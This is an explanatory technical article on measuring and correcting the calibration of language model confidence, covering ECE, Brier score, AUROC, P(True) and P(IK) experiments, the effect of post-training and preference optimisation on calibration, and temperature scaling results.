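# Calibration of language model confidence: token probabilities, semantic uncertainty and disagreement between models

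## What calibration means and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers with that confidence are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct.

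Weather forecasters worked on the same problem long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score forecasts such as "70% chance of rain", and studies of language models still use his score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated over the same years. The average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer network was much higher than its accuracy. Much of the difficulty with language models arises because they can answer in a word or a page, whereas a classifier picks one label from a fixed list.

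### Tokens, sampling and training

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the model's operator sets. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the probabilities as the model learned them. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. Because a higher temperature lowers the top probability, engineers also use it to correct overconfidence after training. The program then draws one token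 at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Developers train a language model in two stages. They first adjust it on a very large body of text until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in it, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both are plausible text. Post-training then uses example dialogues, human preferences or rewards for correct solutions to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

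Post-training also changes the probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point to strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated over next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, where the whole answer is one letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D can then serve directly as confidences. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that post-training degrades this calibration because it usually pushes the model towards a single highly rated response. They also found no calibration figures in the technical reports of the major models that followed OpenAI's GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Most knowledge about the calibration of recent models therefore comes from outside the companies that build them.

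### Why the probability of a string is not the probability of a claim

Most answers are longer than one letter. The probability of a whole string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in reply to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The product is easy to compute and awkward to use as a confidence. One trouble is length. Three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to 0.86 and twenty such tokens to 0.36, though the longer answer may be no less true. Researchers often average the logarithms over the tokens to remove the effect, a repair that works in practice but has little theory behind it, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, remark.

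Wording is the worse trouble. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar imagine a model that must name the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The most probable string gets 0.5, which looks like a coin toss. Yet the model puts 0.9 on the claim that the capital is Paris. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe the same effect with "computer" and "PC": the total probability is fixed, so each wording of a concept takes its share from the others. The probability of a claim $c$ is a sum over every string that expresses it:

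$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list all those strings. In practice researchers sample a number of answers and group the ones that mean the same.

Token-level measures mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. Token entropy is the simplest of them. The entropy of a set of probabilities is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as more options share it. Token entropy averages this quantity over the steps of a single answer, which requires almost no extra computation, but *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that it is computed entirely over tokens. Two phrasings of one fact can therefore raise the average as much as two rival facts.

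Even the 0.9 for Paris is only the probability that the model will answer "Paris" in some wording. To find out whether answers with a 0.9 of this kind are right nine times in ten, one has to count how many are correct.

### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Perfect calibration, in the definition that Guo and colleagues use, means that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

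No finite test can check this exactly, since confidence varies continuously and a given value may occur only once. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. (Some authors swap the axes: Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, place overconfidence above the line.) The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

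$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of all answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

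$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original formula summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well the confidences rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that in medical diagnosis this area equals the chance that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. For a language model it is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

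$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that it ranks them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group. Both groups have an accuracy of 0.6, so the 0.6 group is perfectly calibrated and the 0.9 group is overconfident by 0.3. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared error. At 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, and at 0.6 it is 0.16 and 0.36. The ten errors sum to 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285. The AUROC compares each of the six right answers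 with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the wrong one in 6, and 12 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 0.5 × 12) / 24 = 0.5.

If all ten answers instead get a confidence of 0.6, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, because six of the ten are right. The AUROC stays at 0.5, since every pair of a right and a wrong answer is now tied. These confidences are perfectly calibrated but cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidences of 0.3 for every right answer and 0.2 for every wrong one would separate the two groups completely, yet be very poorly calibrated.

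| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (three right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 on the six right, 0.2 on the four wrong | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For answers grouped by equal confidence, it exactly equals the average squared calibration gap, minus the variance of accuracy between the groups, plus $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy. The first row scores 0.045 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.285, and the last row scores 0.31 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.31. Rescaling the last row's confidences from 0.3 to 1 and from 0.2 to 0 would reduce its score to zero. No rescaling can do this for the second row, because its confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Bad calibration with good discrimination is therefore generally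 a better problem to have than the reverse.

Brier noted in 1950 that a forecaster who cannot tell which days are more likely to have rain does best to give the long-run frequency of rain every day. He also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.

Confidence can be used for selective answering, in which a system declines the questions where its confidence is lowest. For a threshold $t$, coverage is the share of answers with confidence of at least $t$, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. An accuracy–rejection curve, one of the tools covered in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), plots accuracy on the remaining answers against the share of questions declined. In the first row of the table, declining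 the less confident half leaves accuracy at 60%. In the last row, declining the four answers with confidence 0.2 raises it to 100%.

If a system only has to drop the worst fifth of its answers, its confidence scores only need to rank them correctly. Calibration matters when the threshold for answering depends on how much a right answer gains and a wrong one loses. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. The model in the first row would answer because its confidence is 0.9, but it would be right only 60% of the time and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

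Geng and colleagues note that ECE depends on the width of the bins, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within one bin. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.3, and three in each group are right. ECE is 0.3 if each group has its own bin, but 0 if all ten answers share one. In a small sample, chance alone will also produce gaps between confidence and accuracy. Calibration is a property of a model together with a set of questions, as the definition in Nakkiran and colleagues makes explicit, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on mathematics.

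### Proper scoring rules and next-token training

The second row also shows that a forecaster can get a low ECE without any skill by reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster cannot improve, on average, by reporting something other than their real belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected reward when the forecast is $P$ and events follow $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$. Much of the recent literature flips the sign and minimises a loss, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a reported confidence $p$ has an expected Brier score of $0.7(1-p)^2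 + 0.3p^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 at $p = 1$.

The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is strictly proper as well, and it is the one that trains language models. The loss for a base model is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

summed over the training text, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. If 70% of texts continue a given passage with one word and 30% with another, the model reaches the lowest expected loss by giving those words 0.7 and 0.3. This is the basic reason to expect calibration from a base model at all.

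The guarantee holds only for the expected loss, and a network can fit its training data too closely. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier whose error on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its probabilities got worse. The guarantee also applies only to predicting text, so if most texts on a subject repeat a mistake, a model with perfect next-token calibration will give the mistake a high probability.

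Post-training often replaces the logarithmic score with a different reward. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the first of two options has a 70% chance of being right and the second 30%. A model that samples the first option with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 1$. This is the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery show is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Hu and colleagues also list right-or-wrong rewards as one cause of overconfidence.

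### Doubt in the answers and doubt about the model

Confidence applies to a single answer, while Hu and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean how widely the model's probability spreads over all possible answers to a question. Uncertainty in this sense need not lie between 0 and 1.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the matter itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with better information. Liu and colleagues illustrate the aleatoric kind with the question "What is the capital of this country?", which no amount of knowledge can settle without more context. In language models, aleatoric uncertainty is roughly the spread that an open question leaves in the model's own answers, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the model is right. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it in every sample shows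 no spread, but the doubt about whether it is right should be considerable.

Authors draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in different places. Liu and colleagues treat variation between sampled answers as a mixture of both, and count contradictions in the training data as aleatoric. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, report that researchers intend measures of sampling variance to capture epistemic uncertainty and often read entropy as aleatoric. The entropy of a set of sampled answers could therefore be classed as either. They consider the distinction only approximate for language models. This seems right, and it is safer to ask what a given method compares.

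Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to tokens, the agreement in meaning among its sampled answers, and its disagreement with other models. The first two measures come from the model itself, so both can fail to reveal a mistake that it makes confidently every time. Comparing its answers with those of other models may reveal the mistake, if they have not learned it too.

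## Multiple-choice probabilities and self-checks: Anthropic's 2022 models and GPT-4

Much of the work on token probabilities goes back to experiments at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a model's probabilities track whether it is right. The experiments used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI published a short comparison for GPT-4 in 2023. These results are a poor guide to what a current chatbot does because they describe models from 2022 and 2023.

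### Reading confidence from an answer letter

The prompt gives a question, lists lettered answers and ends with "Answer:". The experimenter reads the probabilities the model gives each letter as the next token, and often rescales them to add up to 1. If A, B, C and D get 0.06, 0.72, 0.01 and 0.01, and other tokens share the remaining 0.2, rescaling raises B to 0.9.

Lettered options avoid the problems of wording and length, because each answer has only one form, a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that the model was less well calibrated when it had to write out its chosen option in full.

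Anthropic's researchers tested the lettered multiple-choice format on BIG Bench, a very large collection of tasks from many contributors, and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from school to professional level. They also used smaller tests such as LogiQA, on logic, and TruthfulQA, on popular misconceptions. On most of this material, the largest model's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies of correct answers. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, there was no clear link between accuracy and calibration. LogiQA was hard for the models, but the large ones were still well calibrated on it.

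When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration on MMLU fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. A model can answer ordinary multiple-choice questions by comparing the options, but to use "none of the above" properly it has to judge whether each option is correct, which is much closer to what a user wants to know.

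### P(True): asking the model about its own answer

Real questions rarely come with options, so Kadavath and colleagues turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer" and gives two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "true" option. The proposed answer can be a name, a number or a whole program, because the model always judges it with a single letter.

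They first tried this on answers written by people, pairing the correct option of each BIG Bench question with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. They then tried it on the model's own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing words in stories (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems and programming tasks.

Judging its own answers was harder for the model, because a wrong answer it has just produced is plausible by its own estimate, whereas a random wrong option is often absurd. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and tended to sit near 0.5 whatever the answer, though the model could already rank its answers fairly well. Adding examples therefore improved calibration much more than AUROC.

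Showing the model several of its own attempts helped further. The model answers the same question five times at a temperature of 1, and the second prompt lists all five answers as brainstormed ideas before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who the third US president was, the list reads James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model has to judge Monroe. The list shows the model the rival answers and which one came up twice. This improved results significantly on short-answer tasks, but less on mathematics problems and programs, where attempts are harder to compare.

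P(True) worked well as a filter. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than the average answer, and the difference grew with model size.

### P(IK): predicting whether the model can answer at all

P(True) needs an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to estimate P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They attached an extra output to the model and trained it together with the rest of the network. For the training data, the model answered each trivia question 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The loss was the logarithmic score:

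$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\log p - \tfrac{10}{30}\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 2/3$, the share of right answers. So P(IK) predicts how often the model will be right, which is slightly different from knowledge. Owain Evans, a researcher who commented on the work, gave the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, which it would get right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

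The estimate was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but did less well on other kinds of task, as the results for the largest model show. The second pair of columns is for a version trained on every task in the table except the school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
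|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was even better on arithmetic than on trivia at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. But its probabilities were less accurate on arithmetic, with a worse Brier score. On missing words, its estimates were uniformly far too low, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

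Broader training repaired most of this, but then arithmetic and missing words were no longer new. School mathematics is the only row that tests the broader version on unfamiliar material. Its AUROC rose to 0.752, while its errors changed direction: the model had mostly been underconfident and became overconfident. (The low Brier scores in that row flatter the method, because the model failed most of these problems and a low estimate was nearly always safe.)

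P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant information, even without training for this. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

It is less clear that P(IK) measures anything specific to the model. A network could do well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other did. The second model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model had some information about itself, but gaps of about six points are small, and general difficulty probably explains most of the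 estimate. Researchers were still training models to predict their own accuracy in 2026.

The experimenters also tested a signal that needs no such training: the entropy of 200 sampled answers to each question. They expected the answers to vary less when the model could answer correctly. On trivia, entropy was lower for questions the model got right. On programming tasks, the signal got worse as the models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

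### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2023 OpenAI published two calibration charts for GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU questions, one for the base model and one for the model after post-training. Each chart groups the probabilities the model gave to all four answer letters, including those it did not choose, and plots each group against the share of its letters that were correct. The points lay close to the diagonal for the base model but not for the post-trained model, and OpenAI described the loss of calibration as significant.

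The post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Kadavath and colleagues had briefly examined RLHF versions of their own models and found that they were also badly calibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

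GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, using the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, although the two models differ in more than size.

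### Why preference training breaks the match

A base model reaches its lowest loss when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Training on preferences has a different target. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which does without a separate reward model. For each pair of replies it measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply $y_w$ and away from the other, $y_l$, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model:

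$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The loss is 0.69 when $\beta\Delta$ is 0, about 0.05 when it is 3 and about 0.002 when it is 6. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that the slope of the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two replies apart however far apart they are. Even if the model has no information about a fact, it can reduce the loss by becoming more certain.

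Disagreement among the raters would stop this. If 70% of them prefer the first reply and 30% the second, the average loss is lowest at $\beta\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, $\Delta$ is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds in favour of the first reply by almost 4,800. If the two replies began with equal probability, the first would end up with more than 99.9% of their combined probability, rather than 70%. The 70% is also only the share of raters who preferred the first reply, not the probability that it is true.

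*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that the reward models used in RLHF favour replies with high confidence scores, regardless of the replies' quality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts part of the blame for overconfidence on benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers who train for the headline score therefore have an incentive to make the model guess.

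Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example dialogues, uses the same logarithmic score as base training. If the explanation above is right, it should do little harm to calibration, and the preference and reward stages should do most of it. Two comparisons support this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on identical data with each method. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning both made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs for the classification tasks, the correct label was always preferred to a random wrong one, so nothing in the data limited the push towards certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the Mistral-7B family and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

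Huang and colleagues attribute more of the overconfidence to supervised fine-tuning. They compared Llama 3.1 8B across its training stages and found that supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, already narrowed the spread of probabilities. Preference training then widened the top token's lead. They also ran DPO on Mistral-7B for repeated passes over the same data. Between the first pass and the eighth, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 1,630 to 2,409, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$ in the loss, the model made 1,559 such errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that the lack of a ceiling in ordinary DPO contributes to confident errors, at least under prolonged training. However, Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under ordinary DPO, so the effect depends on the model.

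### How far the finding holds for later models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the letter experiment on MMLU with six newer models whose base and post-trained versions are both public. They also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, a set of markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier comparisons had mixed the two. The base models had never used a template, so the template itself might have caused the post-trained models' poorer calibration.

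| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the ECE by 0.13 on average, and the template added less than 0.03. All six models also became more accurate. The increase in ECE ranged from twofold in the larger Llama to sevenfold in the smaller Gemma, presumably because the companies train their models differently. P(True) also became less well calibrated. Its ECE for Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.65 in the chat version.

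The chat template also affects P(True). Kadavath and colleagues had noted that their base models had no explicit way to distinguish their own words from anyone else's, but a chat template provides one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and P(True) was 0.16 higher on average in the assistant's turn. There, the confidences for the four options of one question, which should add up to 100%, came to roughly 200% or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias at about half the size. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, before asking whether it is true, reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove its cause.

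Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of base and post-trained models on free-form answers to about 22,000 factual questions, using the average token probability as the confidence. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, while the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. The post-trained models also gave far more correct answers at that level, so these multiples overstate the change. Of all answers at that level, 96 to 97% were right for the base models and 74 to 90% for the post-trained ones, which is still a serious loss for anyone who uses the threshold to decide which answers to trust. Sampling again usually didn't expose the errors, because repeated samples gave the same wrong answer in 68% of the cases.

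Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but their figures are less clear. When they removed the chat template, the additional confident errors fell by about half in Mistral-7B, by two thirds in Qwen3-8B and by 85% in Llama 3 8B. The template seems to matter more for open answers than for multiple-choice letters.

There is also evidence that post-training does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured calibration on sorting requests by what the user wants. Of eight pairs of base and post-trained models, five were worse calibrated after post-training and three were better. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. The confidence measure was approximate, and the base models that improved had been poorly calibrated, so they had less calibration to lose. Kadavath and colleagues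 had already found that a base model's good calibration depends on a suitable format. The opposite extreme is polarisation, in which nearly every answer gets almost the same high probability; *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) extended the GPT-4 letter analysis to models from five providers.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so their confidence can be measured at different points. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tracked token probabilities through the working. After reinforcement learning, right and wrong attempts had almost the same confidence at the start, but confidence over the whole attempt helped filter out wrong answers. After on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model judges the attempts of the model being trained, wrong attempts could get higher confidence than right ones, and choosing the most confident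 answer made results worse. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this problem if it keeps them in the same order.

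## Temperature scaling: correcting probabilities after training

Post-hoc recalibration corrects a model's confidence after training without changing its weights. An engineer runs the model on held-out questions with known answers, then fits a small function that maps the model's raw confidence to the share of answers that were correct at that confidence. If 70% of the held-out answers with a raw confidence of 0.95 are correct, the function lowers the confidence of a new answer from 0.95 to about 0.7.

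### Fitting the correction

Temperature scaling uses the temperature $T$ of the softmax as the correction, so that $p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$. For three options with logits 4, 2 and 1, it gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Logit 4 | Logit 2 | Logit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The options keep the same order of probability at every temperature, so the model's top choice and its accuracy do not change.

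To find $T$, the engineer minimises the logarithmic loss on the held-out questions, where $z_i$ are the logits for question $i$ and $y_i$ is its correct option:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\sum_i \log \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

At the minimum, the average logit of the correct options equals the average logit the model's probabilities predict. Suppose every held-out question has the logits above, and the three options are correct 63%, 23% and 14% of the time. The correct option has an average logit of 0.63 × 4 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.12. At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities predict 3.65, which is too high. At a temperature of 2, they predict 3.12, so the fitted temperature is 2.

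Platt scaling and isotonic regression start from one score per answer instead of all the logits. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the score, often the log-odds of the raw confidence. The constant $b$ shifts all confidences up or down, so it can turn a raw 0.5 into 0.3, which no temperature can do when there are only two options.

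Isotonic regression maps raw confidence to corrected confidence with a step function that never decreases. Suppose four groups of equal size have raw confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The middle two accuracies are out of order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a corrected confidence of 0.45. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but in a small sample it also fits random variation.

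### From image classifiers to chat models

When Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling in 2017, they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. On small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which fits a matrix of weights for the logits, raised the ECE to 0.255 because it overfitted the held-out images. A version with a separate factor for each class learned nearly equal factors, so a single factor was enough to correct almost all of the error. These tests assumed that the held-out images and the later ones came from the same source.

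Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models by using the same temperature, 2.5, for all three tests. This suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. Earlier tests for gender bias also suggested this, because the RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

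A model may be more overconfident at some tokens of a free-form answer than at others. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for each token (*Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling*).

### One temperature for sampled answers

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting token probabilities also calibrates confidence in the meaning of an answer. The experiments used chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On two of the datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the models had to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplied a passage containing the answer.

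For each question, the model wrote ten answers. A smaller language model put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, and the final answer was taken from the largest group. The confidence in that answer was the group's share of the ten, so seven answers that mean "Shylock" give a confidence of 0.7. Lamb and colleagues also tried six other formulas for confidence, most of which use the probabilities of the answers.

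They fitted the corrections on about 60,000 questions per dataset, chose settings on 2,000 more and tested on another 2,000. The loss uses only the tokens of the reference answers, so the fitting doesn't take into account which answers share a meaning. They compared the corrections with two fixed temperatures from earlier work, the token-by-token temperatures of Xie and colleagues, and a form of Platt scaling with a factor and a shift for every token in the vocabulary. The table gives the calibration error for the simple share of ten answers, measured as an ECE with the same number of answers in each bin.

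| Model and dataset | Fixed, listed as 1 | Fixed, listed as 0.5 | One fitted temperature | Token-by-token | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (T = 1.26) | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (T = 2.00) | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (T = 1.38) | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (T = 1.80) | 0.204 | 0.170 |
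| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (T = 2.41) | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (T = 1.75) | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (T = 1.18) | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Ministral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (T = 1.70) | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Ministral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 (T = 1.09) | 0.112 | 0.090 |

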